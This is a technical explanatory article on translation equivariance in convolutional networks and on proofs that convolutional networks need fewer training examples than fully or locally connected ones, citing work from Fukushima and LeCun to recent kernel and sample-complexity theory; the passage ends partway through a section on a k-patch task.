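# Translation equivariance, learning from small datasets, and whether transformers can acquire it

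## What translation equivariance means and why convolution has it

A function is translation equivariant if shifting its input in space or time, such as an image or a sound recording, shifts its output by a corresponding amount. Convolutional neural networks have this property, at least approximately, because they apply the same small filter at every position of an image. This property is a standard explanation of why they learn to recognise images from relatively few examples.

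A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights on a set of labelled examples until the outputs match the labels. Each number that a layer computes is called a unit. In a fully connected network (FCN), each unit depends on the whole input and has its own weights. In a convolutional network (CNN), each unit uses only a small neighbourhood of the input (locality), and units at different positions use the same weights (weight sharing). A locally connected network (LCN) has locality but not weight sharing.

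These constraints only reduce the set of functions a network can compute. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, point out that a wide enough fully-connected network can reproduce any CNN, because training could in principle set the unneeded connections to zero and make the remaining weights equal across positions. Yet a CNN trained on the same images usually does better on new ones. Since the fully-connected network can compute the same functions, the CNN's advantage must come from which function training finds among the many that fit the examples.

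Whatever settles that choice is usually called an inductive bias. Tom Mitchell's definition, which *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes, covers any basis for choosing one generalisation over another apart from consistency with the training examples. Mitchell argued that every learner needs one, since the examples alone never determine a generalisation. A bias can be a hard restriction on the functions a model can represent, or a preference among functions that fit equally well, which *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls a soft inductive bias. Weight sharing is a hard restriction. A wide FCN can represent the shift-symmetric solutions, but nothing in its architecture favours them.

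Sample complexity measures how much a good bias helps. In the definition Li and colleagues use, it is the smallest number of training examples a learning algorithm needs to reach an error of at most ε on new data with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε is the tolerable error and δ is the tolerable risk of failure. Two networks that can represent the same functions may differ widely in sample complexity, and there are proofs of this for some tasks.

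Data augmentation can supply the missing preference by training the network on transformed copies of each example, such as slightly shifted photographs, with the label kept or transformed to match. It can help even a network with convolutions. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) reports that the error of a 44-layer CNN on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, fell from 9.45% to 5.61% when horizontal flips and small translations were added to the training images. Ordinary convolution is not equivariant to flips, so the flips may account for much of that gain.

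### The definition

Write $T_s$ for the operation that shifts an input by $s$ positions, so that $(T_s x)_k = x_{k-s}$. The algebra is cleanest for cyclic shifts, in which whatever leaves one end comes back in at the other. A function $f$ is translation equivariant if, for every shift $s$ and every input $x$,

$$f(T_s x) = T'_s f(x),$$

where $T'_s$ is some fixed transformation of the output that depends on $s$ but not on $x$. Invariance is the special case in which $T'_s$ does nothing, so that $f(T_s x) = f(x)$.

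The output transformation can differ from the input transformation. Cohen and Welling only require each to compose consistently, so that applying the transformation for $s$ and then the one for $t$ is the same as applying the one for $s + t$, for both the input and the output. For a plain convolution layer, the output transformation $T'_s$ is the same shift as the input transformation. Whether a program should be equivariant or invariant depends on the task. A program that outlines the cat in a photograph should be equivariant, because the outline should move with the cat, while a program that only outputs the word "cat" should be invariant.

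The orbit of an input is the set of all its shifted versions. A 32×32 image has up to 1,024 cyclic shifts, counting the unshifted original, and an invariant function gives the same output for all of them. One labelled image therefore determines the output for its whole orbit, which is the intuition for why invariance reduces the data needed. Cohen and Welling point out that if an equivariant function gives the same output for two different inputs, such as two photographs of faces, it must also give matching outputs when both are shifted by the same amount, even if the training set contained no shifted faces.

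Although a classifier's goal is invariance, making it invariant from the first layer would discard information about how features are arranged. If a layer outputs only whether an eye, a nose and a mouth occur somewhere in the picture, no later layer can recover the fact that the eyes sit above the mouth. Equivariant layers preserve this arrangement and shift it with the input, so the network can discard position only at the end.

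### Six numbers and a filter

Take the signal $x = (0, 2, 2, 6, 1, 0)$ and a filter with weights 1 and −1 that subtracts each number's left-hand neighbour from it: $y_k = x_k - x_{k-1}$. The shifts are cyclic, so the left-hand neighbour of the first number is the last one. The filter is a crude edge detector, with large outputs where the signal jumps.

Filtering first gives $y = (0, 2, 0, 4, -5, -1)$. Shifting this result two places to the right gives $(-5, -1, 0, 2, 0, 4)$.

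Shifting first gives the signal $(1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 6)$. Filtering that gives $(1-6,\ 0-1,\ 0-0,\ 2-0,\ 2-2,\ 6-2) = (-5, -1, 0, 2, 0, 4)$, the same result as filtering first and then shifting.

Weight sharing makes convolution equivariant. Suppose the fourth position has its own weights, 2 and −2 instead of 1 and −1, as an LCN would allow. Filtering and then shifting now gives $(-5, -1, 0, 2, 0, 8)$, because the jump from 2 to 6 is at the fourth position when the filter is applied, so its output is doubled. Shifting and then filtering gives $(-5, -1, 0, 4, 0, 4)$, because the shift has moved the jump from 0 to 2 into the fourth position, so that jump's output is doubled instead. An LCN is equivariant only if its separate filters happen to be identical.

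### Why a shift-equivariant linear layer must be a convolution

The example shows that sharing a filter is enough for equivariance. For linear maps and cyclic shifts, sharing a filter is also necessary.

*Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) derives this by comparing matrix entries. Let $W$ be any $N \times N$ matrix, and require that $W T_s = T_s W$ for every $s$. Multiplying by $T_s$ on the right moves the columns of $W$, and multiplying by $T_s$ on the left moves its rows, so the requirement reads

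$$W_{m,\,n+s} = W_{m-s,\,n} \quad\text{for all } m, n, s,$$

with indices that wrap around at $N$. Replace $n$ with $n - s$ and it becomes

$$W_{m,n} = W_{m-s,\,n-s}.$$

Moving both indices by the same amount leaves the entry unchanged. Choosing $s = n$ gives $W_{m,n} = W_{m-n,\,0}$, so every entry depends only on the difference $m - n$, and the first column fixes the whole matrix. Call the entries of that column $a_0, \dots, a_{N-1}$. Then

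$$(Wx)_m = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} a_{m-n}\, x_n,$$

which is the definition of a circular convolution of $x$ with the filter $a$. Mathematicians call a matrix of this form circulant. The edge detector above corresponds to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0&0&-1\\ -1&1&0&0&0&0\\ 0&-1&1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&-1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&-1&1&0\\ 0&0&0&0&-1&1 \end{pmatrix},$$

in which each row is the row above it moved one place to the right.

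*RotaTouille* (2025), a paper on networks for closed contours, gives a proof that some readers may find more intuitive. It starts with the linear map's output for a signal that is 1 at position 0 and zero elsewhere. Because the map is equivariant, moving the 1 to another position shifts this output by the same amount. Any signal is a weighted sum of such single spikes, so by linearity its output is the same weighted sum of the shifted outputs, which is a convolution with the original spike's output as the filter.

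Checking equivariance for the one-step shift is enough, because every other cyclic shift repeats it. *Discovering Transforms* (Bamieh, 2018) states that a matrix is circulant if and only if it commutes with the one-step shift. The paper also shows that all circulant matrices share one set of eigenvectors, the discrete waves of Fourier analysis. A circular convolution therefore rescales each frequency in a signal by its own factor and never converts one frequency into another.

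The requirement cuts the number of free weights from $N^2$ to $N$, or from 36 to 6 for the short signal above. *Pixel-Translation-Equivariant Quantum Convolutional Neural Networks via Fourier Multiplexers* (2026) equates weight sharing in CNNs with enforcing this commutation rule. That equivalence depends on linearity. Dividing every number in a signal by the largest one is equivariant but is not a convolution, and a nonlinear layer that mixes positions has to be checked for equivariance separately.

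### From one layer to a whole network

A CNN also has nonlinear steps. Each applies the same function σ to every position separately, so shifting the signal before or after applying σ gives the same result: $\sigma(T_s x) = T_s\,\sigma(x)$. In the example, setting negative numbers to zero gives $(0, 2, 0, 4, 0, 0)$ for the original signal and $(0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 4)$ for the shifted one, still two places apart. This argument covers only shifts by whole steps. When a scene moves by half a pixel, the camera records different values, so the new image is not a shifted copy of the old one.

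Layers also add constants, called biases, to their outputs. For equivariance, the bias must be the same at every position of a feature map, the grid of outputs that one filter produces. A real layer usually has many filters and many input channels (the three colours of a photograph, for instance), and each pairing of an input channel with an output map has its own filter, shared across positions. Cohen and Welling show that other common operations also commute with shifts, including taking the maximum over a small window around each position and adding two equivariant feature maps.

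Equivariant layers can be stacked to any depth. If $f(T_s x) = T'_s f(x)$ and the next layer satisfies $g(T'_s z) = T''_s g(z)$, then

$$g(f(T_s x)) = g(T'_s f(x)) = T''_s\, g(f(x)).$$

For purely linear layers, Bamieh shows explicitly that the product of two circulant matrices is another circulant matrix, whose filter is the convolution of the two original filters.

Global average pooling turns equivariance into the invariance that a classifier needs. It replaces each feature map with its mean over all positions, and a cyclic shift leaves this mean unchanged because it only reorders the values. In the example, the mean is $(2 + 4)/6 = 1$ for both versions of the signal. Anything the network computes from these means is also invariant. Without such a step, an equivariant network is not necessarily invariant. A CNN that ends in a fully connected layer has separate weights for each position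 of the final feature maps, so its output can change when they shift.

In practice, convolution is only approximately translation equivariant. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) describes convolution layers as equivariant to shifts by whole pixels, except near the image border. Strides and aliasing weaken the property further in complete networks.

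### Weight sharing without locality

The "convolutional bias" has two parts, though people often speak of it as a single thing, and counting weights helps to distinguish them. A layer that maps a one-channel 32×32 image to another of the same size has 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs. In counting its weights, we ignore biases and let windows wrap around at the edges.

| What each output unit reads | Separate weights at each position | Shared weights |
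|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 1,048,576 (FCN) | 1,024 |
| A 3×3 window | 9,216 (LCN) | 9 (CNN) |

Locality divides the number of weights by about 114, and sharing divides it by 1,024. The derivation above describes the top right-hand cell, which discussions of CNNs rarely mention. A filter as large as the image is still equivariant, because the proof holds even if none of the $a_k$ is zero. So equivariance does not imply locality. The converse is also false, since the LCN is local but not equivariant.

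Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, make the same separation in a mathematical model of learning. Their inputs have $P$ positions on a ring, and their CNN and LCN read identical windows, so they differ only in that the LCN has $P$ times as many weights. Both networks sum their units' outputs over all positions, which guarantees that the CNN's output is invariant to cyclic shifts. The LCN generally has this invariance only if all its filters are identical, which it has to learn from data. Widening the window, up to the entire input, changes the locality without affecting the weight sharing.

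Having fewer weights suggests that a network needs fewer training examples, but doesn't prove it. According to Li and colleagues, practitioners explain the gap between CNNs and FCNs by saying that CNNs match the structure of images and so need fewer parameters to fit them, and that models with fewer parameters generalise better. In 2020, Li and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet made this explanation rigorous.

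### From the neocognitron to other symmetries

The idea of copying one detector across the visual field is older than the training methods that made it famous. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, wanted to fix a fault in his earlier network, the cognitron, which treated the same pattern at two positions as two different patterns. The neocognitron groups its cells into planes. All the cells in a plane have the same arrangement of input connections, displaced from cell to cell, so when a pattern moves, another cell in the same plane responds in place of the first. To keep the connections identical during learning, which used no labels, the procedure picked at most one strongly responding cell in each plane for each pattern, strengthened its connections, and gave every other cell in that plane the same increments. Further layers of cells, each responding whenever any detector in a small area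 did, added tolerance to small displacements, and in computer simulations the last layer's response did not depend on position. Fukushima took the layout from a model of the visual cortex but conceded that nobody knew whether real synapses develop together in this way.

Yann LeCun (who then spelled his name Le Cun) brought the design together with backpropagation, the method of training from labelled examples that is now standard. His 1989 report *Generalization and Network Design Strategies* compared five networks on 480 small images of handwritten digits, 320 for training and 160 for testing. Every network classified all the training images correctly. They differed on the test images:

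| Hidden layers | Free parameters | Correct on test images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,570 | 80.0% |
| One fully connected | 3,214 | 87.0% |
| Two locally connected | 1,226 | 88.5% |
| One convolutional, one locally connected | 1,132 | 94.0% |
| Two convolutional | 1,060 | 98.4% |

This is a small example of inductive bias, since the networks fit the training data equally well but generalised very differently. The number of parameters does not fully explain the difference, because the fifth network had only 14% fewer than the third, yet the error fell from 11.5% to 1.6%. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of weight sharing, because the fifth network also had over four times as many connections as the third. The dataset also strongly favoured networks with built-in shift symmetry. LeCun made the 480 images by placing each of 120 drawings at four horizontal positions, then split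 them at random, so most test images had shifted copies in the training set. The convolutional layers were also not exactly equivariant, because each unit had its own bias term.

A larger network from the same period read digits from real US zip codes. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues argued that a fully connected network powerful enough for the task would have far too many parameters to generalise, and that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in others. The 576 units in their first layer share 26 weights, including the bias; with separate weights, they would need 14,976. The whole network has 98,442 connections but only 2,578 free parameters, a reduction they call an interesting side-effect. It misclassified 3.4% of the test digits. They mention equivariance only briefly, noting that "shifting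 the input will shift the result on the feature map".

Cohen and Welling (2016) treated translation as one symmetry among several. An ordinary CNN is not equivariant to rotation, because a filter for vertical edges no longer responds to the same edges when the picture is turned by 90 degrees. Cohen and Welling's layers apply each filter at every position in four orientations, or in eight versions if reflections are included, and record which version produced each output. The proof that these layers are equivariant is the same as the proof for shifts, with a general transformation in place of the shift. The converse also generalizes. *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) reviews a theorem by Kondor and Trivedi that a network alternating linear maps with pointwise nonlinearities is equivariant to a group of transformations if and only if it has a convolutional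 structure for that group.

Cohen and Welling's experiments also tested the argument against early invariance. On a set of randomly rotated handwritten digits, an ordinary CNN had an error of 5.03%. A version that discarded orientation after every layer had an error of 3.21%, and one that kept it until after the last convolution had an error of 2.28%, with roughly the same number of parameters as the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, without augmentation, adding rotations and reflections cut the error of the 44-layer network from 9.45% to 6.46%. Part of that gain may come from the larger internal representation that the extra orientations create. Still, most objects in CIFAR-10 are upright, and Cohen and Welling concluded that a network can benefit from built-in symmetry even when the dataset is not fully symmetric.

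## Why fully connected networks need more training examples

A CNN's far smaller number of weights is not enough to determine how many training images it saves. Bounds based on the number of weights, or on subtler measures of how many functions a network can represent, are upper bounds, so they give a number of examples that is sufficient but may not be necessary. A network with a looser bound may still learn from just as few examples.

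A lower bound based on the architecture alone also cannot prove that fully connected networks (FCNs) need more examples than CNNs. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) explain in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* that an unrestricted training algorithm could train a CNN on the examples and copy the result into the FCN's weights, so the FCN would need exactly as many examples as the CNN. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) point out in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* that ordinary training might favour symmetric solutions on many tasks, whatever the architecture. A proof that FCNs need more examples therefore has to take into account what particular training algorithms do.

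### Rotations in pixel space

Li and colleagues start from a symmetry of gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. An image with $d$ pixels is a point in $d$-dimensional space. An orthogonal matrix $R$ rotates or reflects that space without changing any length or angle. Reordering the pixels in a fixed way is one example, but most rotations mix all the pixels together and make a photograph look like noise.

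Suppose we train one FCN on images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and another on $Rx_1, \dots, Rx_n$ with the same labels. Li and colleagues prove that if the starting weights are drawn independently from Gaussian distributions, the first network's prediction for a new image $x$ has the same distribution as the second network's prediction for $Rx$. They call a training algorithm with this property orthogonally equivariant.

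The proof begins with the first layer, which multiplies the image by a weight matrix $W$. Since

$$Wx = (WR^{-1})(Rx),$$

a network with first-layer weights $WR^{-1}$ gives the same output for the rotated image as the original network gives for the original image. The later layers receive identical inputs and need no change.

Gradient descent preserves this match. In linear regression with weights $w$, one step is

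$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If we replace every $x_i$ with $Rx_i$ and $w$ with $Rw$, the products $w \cdot x_i$ stay the same and the whole step is multiplied by $R$. The two sets of weights therefore still match after the step, and so after any number of steps. The same calculation applies to each unit in the first layer of a deep network.

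Finally, Gaussian starting weights are distributed the same way in every direction in pixel space, so $WR^{-1}$ is as likely a starting point as $W$. The result holds for any depth and width, and also with momentum, changing step sizes and the usual penalty on the sum of squared weights. Because the proof only concerns the first layer, the result still holds when convolutions follow a fully connected first layer.

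An FCN trained this way would on average classify photographs just as accurately if someone had scrambled the pixels of every training and test image in the same way. It cannot use the fact that neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. A CNN can use this fact, so scrambling would make it less accurate, because pixels that belong together would no longer fall inside one small filter.

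### One non-zero pixel

Li and colleagues first show on a very simple task that this symmetry makes a network need more training examples. Each image has a single non-zero pixel, which is equally likely to be any of the $d$ pixels and equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the sign of that pixel.

Rotations preserve inner products, and the inner products among a set of vectors determine those vectors up to a rotation or reflection. For a given training set, an orthogonally equivariant algorithm's prediction for a new image can therefore depend only on the image's inner products with the training images. If the new image's non-zero pixel was zero in every training image, these inner products are all zero whether the pixel is $+1$ or $-1$, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases and is wrong half the time.

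With fewer than $d/2$ training examples, at least half the pixels are zero in every example, so the expected error is at least 1/4. For 1,000 pixels, this bound still applies at 499 examples, and reducing the error to 5% takes about 2,300 because many examples repeat pixels that earlier ones covered. A network that applies one shared weight to every pixel and adds up the results needs only one example to determine whether that weight should be positive or negative.

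### Which half has the larger norm

The main theorem concerns a harder task. Each input has $2d$ independent Gaussian numbers, and the label says whether the first half or the second half has the larger sum of squares. Li and colleagues prove that there is a fixed error level, the same for every $d$, that no orthogonally equivariant algorithm can reach without a number of examples of order $d^2$. A suitable two-layer CNN reaches error $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ from a number of examples of order

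$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

which does not depend on $d$ at all. Gradient descent on the CNN's output layer is enough to find the solution.

The lower bound follows from counting labelling rules. Rotating a cloud of independent Gaussian numbers leaves its distribution unchanged, so an orthogonally equivariant algorithm that learns this rule must learn every rotated version of it from the same number of examples. Write $a$ and $b$ for the two halves of the input. The rotated versions include every rule of the form

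$$\text{label} = \operatorname{sign}(a^\top U b),$$

where $U$ is any orthogonal $d \times d$ matrix. Such a matrix has $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters, and the number of these rules that disagree with one another on at least a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs is at least $(C/\varepsilon)^{d(d-1)/2}$ for some constant $C$. The inputs have the same distribution under every rule, so only the labels carry information about which rule is correct, and each label carries at most one bit. Identifying the rule therefore takes a number of labels of order $d^2$.

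The Gaussian task fixes the input distribution, and this same task is hard for every orthogonally equivariant algorithm. An older kind of argument, based on the capacity of the rotated family, shows only that each algorithm fails on some distribution, so a task that is hard with one step size might be easy with another.

A related result covers labels that are real numbers, each a weighted sum of the squared pixels with unknown weights. For 1,024-pixel images, an orthogonally equivariant algorithm needs at least 262,911 examples to reach half the squared error of always guessing zero, while a two-layer CNN needs at most 1,024 examples.

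However, these theorems are weak evidence about the role of translation. The CNN for the two-halves task uses a filter one pixel wide, squares each result, adds up the squares within each half and gives each half its own output weight. It needs separate weights because the label depends on position. Shifting the input cyclically by half its length swaps the halves and reverses the label. A fully shift-invariant network would give both versions the same label and so get one of them wrong, for an error of 50%. The theorem proves that an FCN needs more examples than this CNN, but shift invariance cannot be the reason.

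A network can also avoid the handicap without convolution. In *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026) study labels whose probabilities depend on only $s$ of the $d$ inputs, when the number of examples $n$ is larger than $d$. They prove that the loss of every algorithm with the rotation symmetry exceeds the best achievable loss by at least the order of $(d-1)/n$. Gradient descent reduces this excess to the order of $s \log d / n$ if each weight is written as a product of two trainable numbers, which favours solutions with few large weights. For $d = 1000$ and $s = 10$, the numerators are 999 and about 69. The gap disappears if the training set gives the exact probability of each label instead of a label drawn at random according to those probabilities.

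### Adam and a test on photographs

Many practitioners train with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. This ties the algorithm to the individual pixels, so the argument about rotations doesn't apply. Reordering the pixels still only reorders the weights, so Adam on an FCN is permutation equivariant. Li and colleagues use this property to prove a weaker gap.

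The task resembles recognising a texture. A one-dimensional black image contains two white pixels, either side by side or with one black pixel between them, and the label indicates which. Suppose a test image has white pixels at positions 500 and 501, and that positions 501 and 502 are black in every training image. Swapping those two positions leaves the training set unchanged but turns the test image into one with white pixels at 500 and 502, which has the opposite label. A permutation-equivariant algorithm must treat the two test images alike, so its average error rate across them is at least 50%.

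A fully connected network needs at least $d/10$ examples to reach an expected error of 1/4 on images of $d$ pixels, or 103 examples for 1,024 pixels. For a CNN, 8 examples are enough to reach zero error with 99% probability, whatever the image size. Translation does explain the difference here, because all the images in a class are shifts of one another, so a shift-invariant network needs only one example of each class.

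Li and colleagues also trained networks on 32×32 colour images, labelled by whether the first colour channel had a larger norm than the second. Shifting an image does not change its label, because a shift moves values within a channel and never between channels. The three-layer CNNs had 10 channels in each hidden layer, and the three-layer FCNs had 10,000 units. The CNNs did consistently better on Gaussian noise and on CIFAR-10 photographs. The results on photographs show that the gap does not depend on Gaussian inputs, although the labels were still artificial.

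Lahoti and colleagues object that comparing the norms of an input's two halves is unlike recognising a cat, where a local pattern can appear anywhere against an irrelevant background. They prove that CNNs also need fewer examples than FCNs on a task of that kind, in which a fixed pattern appears in a random patch of a noisy image.

### Averaging over an orbit

We can measure what shift invariance itself contributes by comparing a learning method with a version of the same method that has the symmetry built in. This comparison tests whether one labelled image with an orbit of 1,024 shifts is worth 1,024 labelled examples.

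Any predictor $f$ can be made invariant by averaging its outputs over the orbit. If $G$ is the group of all cyclic shifts and $|G|$ is their number, define

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{s \in G} f(T_s x), \qquad f^\perp = f - \bar f.$$

The average $\bar f$ gives the same output for every image in an orbit, while the remainder $f^\perp$ averages to zero over each orbit. If $f$ is invariant, the remainder is zero everywhere.

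Elesedy and Zaidi work out how much test error averaging removes. Suppose the labels are $y = f^*(x) + \text{noise}$, where $f^*$ is invariant and the noise has mean zero and is independent of $x$. Suppose also that every image is as likely as each of its shifts. Expanding the squares gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-f)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(y-\bar f)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(f^\perp)^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[(f^*-\bar f)\, f^\perp].$$

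The last term is zero because $f^* - \bar f$ is constant on each orbit and $f^\perp$ averages to zero there. Under these assumptions, averaging therefore lowers the test error by exactly the mean square of $f^\perp$, the part of the predictor that violates the symmetry.

Linear regression shows where that part comes from. Averaging $w \cdot x$ over cyclic shifts replaces every weight with the mean weight, so $(3, 1, 2)$ becomes $(2, 2, 2)$ and the remainder is $(1, -1, 0)$. In general the remainder has $d-1$ free directions. For independent Gaussian pixels, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and $n > d+1$ examples, Elesedy and Zaidi's formula gives an average reduction in the test error of

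$$\sigma^2\, \frac{d-1}{n-d-1}.$$

With 100 pixels and 201 examples, this reduction is $0.99\sigma^2$, or 99% of the ordinary least-squares fit's total error of $1.00\sigma^2$ beyond the unavoidable noise. All of that error is variance. Noise in the labels scatters the fitted weights around the correct ones, and averaging cancels the scatter in every direction that violates the symmetry. With fewer examples than pixels, averaging helps even without noise, because the examples no longer determine the weights.

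The example overstates the benefit of invariance, since the only shift-invariant linear functions of an image are multiples of its total brightness. It also shows that the number of training examples saved depends on how much less there is to estimate, which the size of the orbit does not determine by itself. Invariance to all $d!$ reorderings of the pixels leaves the same functions as invariance to the $d$ shifts, so it saves the same number of examples.

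### When the saving equals the size of the group

For richer classes of functions, the saving does approach the number of shifts. With five pixels, for example, a general quadratic function needs a coefficient for each of the 15 products of two pixels (counting squares). A shift-invariant one needs only three: one for the squares, one for products of adjacent pixels and one for products of pixels two steps apart. This reduces the number of coefficients by a factor of five, which is also the number of shifts. Invariance to all 120 reorderings of the pixels still leaves two coefficients, a reduction by a factor of only 7.5.

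Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021) prove in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* that the fraction of independent polynomials that are invariant tends to $1/|G|$ as their degree grows. They apply this to kernel ridge regression, which predicts a label by comparing the new input with every training input using a fixed similarity function, the kernel. Their ordinary kernels depend only on inner products, so they have the same rotation symmetry as an FCN. One of these kernels arises from infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. The invariant version of a kernel averages the similarity over all shifts of one of the two inputs.

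For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere of fixed dimension, the invariant kernel performs as if it had more examples, by a factor that approaches $|G|$, the number of transformations in the group, as the dataset grows. For cyclic shifts of $d$ pixels, that limit is $d$. Other groups can approach their limits much more slowly. Bietti and colleagues ran an experiment on inputs with 12 coordinates, using targets that were invariant to separate cyclic shifts within blocks. Blocks of two give 64 transformations and blocks of six give only 36, but the gain appeared at smaller sample sizes for the blocks of six.

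*Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) studies inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere or from all strings of $+1$ and $-1$, with the number of pixels $d$ growing along with the dataset. To fit an invariant polynomial of degree $\ell$, an ordinary kernel needs many more than $d^\ell$ examples, while an invariant kernel needs many more than $d^{\ell-1}$. Ignoring constants, a quadratic rule on 1,024 pixels takes about a million examples with the ordinary kernel and about a thousand with the invariant one. The filters in this model are as wide as the image, so locality contributes nothing to the saving. Mei and colleagues also warn against estimating the saving from the size of an input's orbit, the set of its shifted copies. Signals built from $d$ frequencies can be shifted continuously, so the orbit is infinite, but the saving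 is still only a factor of order $d$.

Mei and colleagues also find that averaging the finished predictor gives no significant improvement over the ordinary kernel, even though Elesedy and Zaidi prove that it never hurts. These results are compatible because most of the error in Mei and colleagues' setting comes from higher-degree parts of the target that the ordinary kernel has not fitted at all. Averaging only removes the parts of the predictor that violate the symmetry, so it can't add the missing ones. The symmetry has to be imposed during fitting, either through the kernel or, equivalently for kernels, by adding shifted copies of the training data.

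*The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (Tahmasebi and Jegelka, 2023) extends the result from spheres to a wide range of smooth, bounded input spaces, for targets that are invariant and smooth. When the group $G$ is finite, $n$ examples with the invariance built in are as useful as $n \times |G|$ examples without it, and the paper proves that no other method could improve on the resulting rate by more than a constant factor. For images of $m \times m$ pixels under cyclic shifts, $|G|$ is $m^2$, or 1,024 for a 32×32 image.

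Even if symmetry cuts the number of examples needed a thousandfold, the number left can still be impractically large. If we assume only that the target function doesn't change too abruptly, Bietti and colleagues' bound on the error shrinks like $n^{-2/(d+1)}$ for $n$ examples and $d$ pixels. With 1,024 pixels, multiplying the effective number of examples by 1,024 lowers the bound by only about 1.3%. Learning from realistic datasets must therefore exploit more than symmetry, and they suggest locality, depth and feature learning as candidates.

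Kernel theory does not account for feature learning, because it fixes the similarity function before training, whereas a practical CNN learns its filters from the data. In October 2026, Mori and Weber described the separate effects of locality and weight sharing as largely unresolved when networks learn features. They also noted that most analyses assume independent inputs, while nearby pixels in photographs are strongly correlated. In their model, such correlations can reduce the advantage of weight sharing.

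### When labels depend on position

All the results on averaging require an invariant target. Real labels may violate this: a road sign means the same anywhere in a photograph, but a bright patch at the top of a landscape is more likely to be sky than one at the bottom. Suppose the target has a part $f^{*\perp}$ that changes with position. An invariant predictor can never learn it, so its mean square remains as error however large the dataset becomes. Repeating the earlier calculation, averaging now lowers the test error by

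$$\mathbb{E}[(f^\perp - f^{*\perp})^2] - \mathbb{E}[(f^{*\perp})^2].$$

The first term is the error in the predictor's estimate of the position-dependent part, which shrinks as examples accumulate. The second is the error from ignoring that part, which stays fixed. In the regression with 100 pixels, let the noise variance be 1 and the position-dependent part have a mean square of 0.1. The two terms are equal when $99/(n-101) = 0.1$, at $n = 1{,}091$. With 102 to 1,090 examples, imposing the symmetry reduces the average error even though the symmetry is false. With more than 1,091, imposing it increases the average error.

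## The separate effects of weight sharing and locality

The gap Li and colleagues proved between CNNs and FCNs could come from weight sharing or locality. A locally connected network (LCN) can serve as a control because it has locality without weight sharing. Any difference between it and a CNN with the same windows comes from sharing, and any difference between it and an FCN comes from locality.

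### What each constraint rules out

Wang and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, proved different rates for the three networks on a single task. The input consists of $4d$ independent Gaussian numbers, grouped into $2d$ neighbouring pairs. Write $u_j$ for the square of the first number in pair $j$ minus the square of the second. The target, apart from a cap on its size, is

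$$h = \frac{(u_1 + \dots + u_d)\,(u_{d+1} + \dots + u_{2d})}{d}.$$

The target function adds up the differences in each half of the input and multiplies the two totals. Ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors, a convolutional network needs at most about $\log^2 d$ examples to learn it, where $d$ is the input dimension. A locally connected network needs about $d$, and a fully connected network needs at least about $d^2$. For $d = 1{,}024$, these expressions come to 100 (with base-2 logarithms), 1,024 and about a million.

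The explanation extends the argument about rotations in pixel space. Suppose we swap the two numbers of one pair in every training and test example. Swapping the LCN's two weights for that pair cancels the change exactly. The usual random initialization makes both arrangements of the weights equally likely, and gradient descent and Adam preserve the match at every step. On average, an LCN therefore learns the altered task as well as the original. Each swap reverses the sign of one term in the target, and there are $2d$ pairs, so the LCN must learn about $2d$ signs from noisy labels, which takes on the order of $d$ examples.

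An FCN can cancel any rotation of all $4d$ numbers. These rotations have on the order of $d^2$ free parameters, which is why the FCN needs much more training data. A CNN applies the same two weights to every pair, so it can only cancel a swap made in all the pairs together. That swap changes the sign of both totals and leaves the target unchanged, so the CNN doesn't have to learn any signs. Locality rules out rotations that mix distant inputs, and weight sharing rules out changes that treat pairs differently.

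The upper bounds assume that training finds the best fit under a penalty on large weights, while the lower bounds apply to stochastic gradient descent (and, for the LCN, also to Adam). The theorems therefore don't guarantee that gradient descent would train the CNN from $\log^2 d$ examples.

The target is also not invariant to shifts, because moving the input two places carries one pair from each half into the other and changes both totals. The CNN benefits because it can compute all the differences and sums with a few reused weights, about $\log d$ in total. Behboodi and Cesa (2024) found something similar in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, where some kinds of weight sharing that do not make the network equivariant gave an error bound similar to the one for equivariant sharing. Weight sharing can apparently reduce the number of examples needed even when it does not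 produce the symmetry that usually justifies it.

### One signal in any of k patches

Lahoti and colleagues object to Wang and Wu's task for the same reason they object to the earlier task, which compares two halves of an input. In their own task, an image has $k$ patches of $d$ numbers each. An unknown signal vector of length 1 appears in one randomly chosen patch, with a plus or minus sign that determines the label. Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ covers the whole image.

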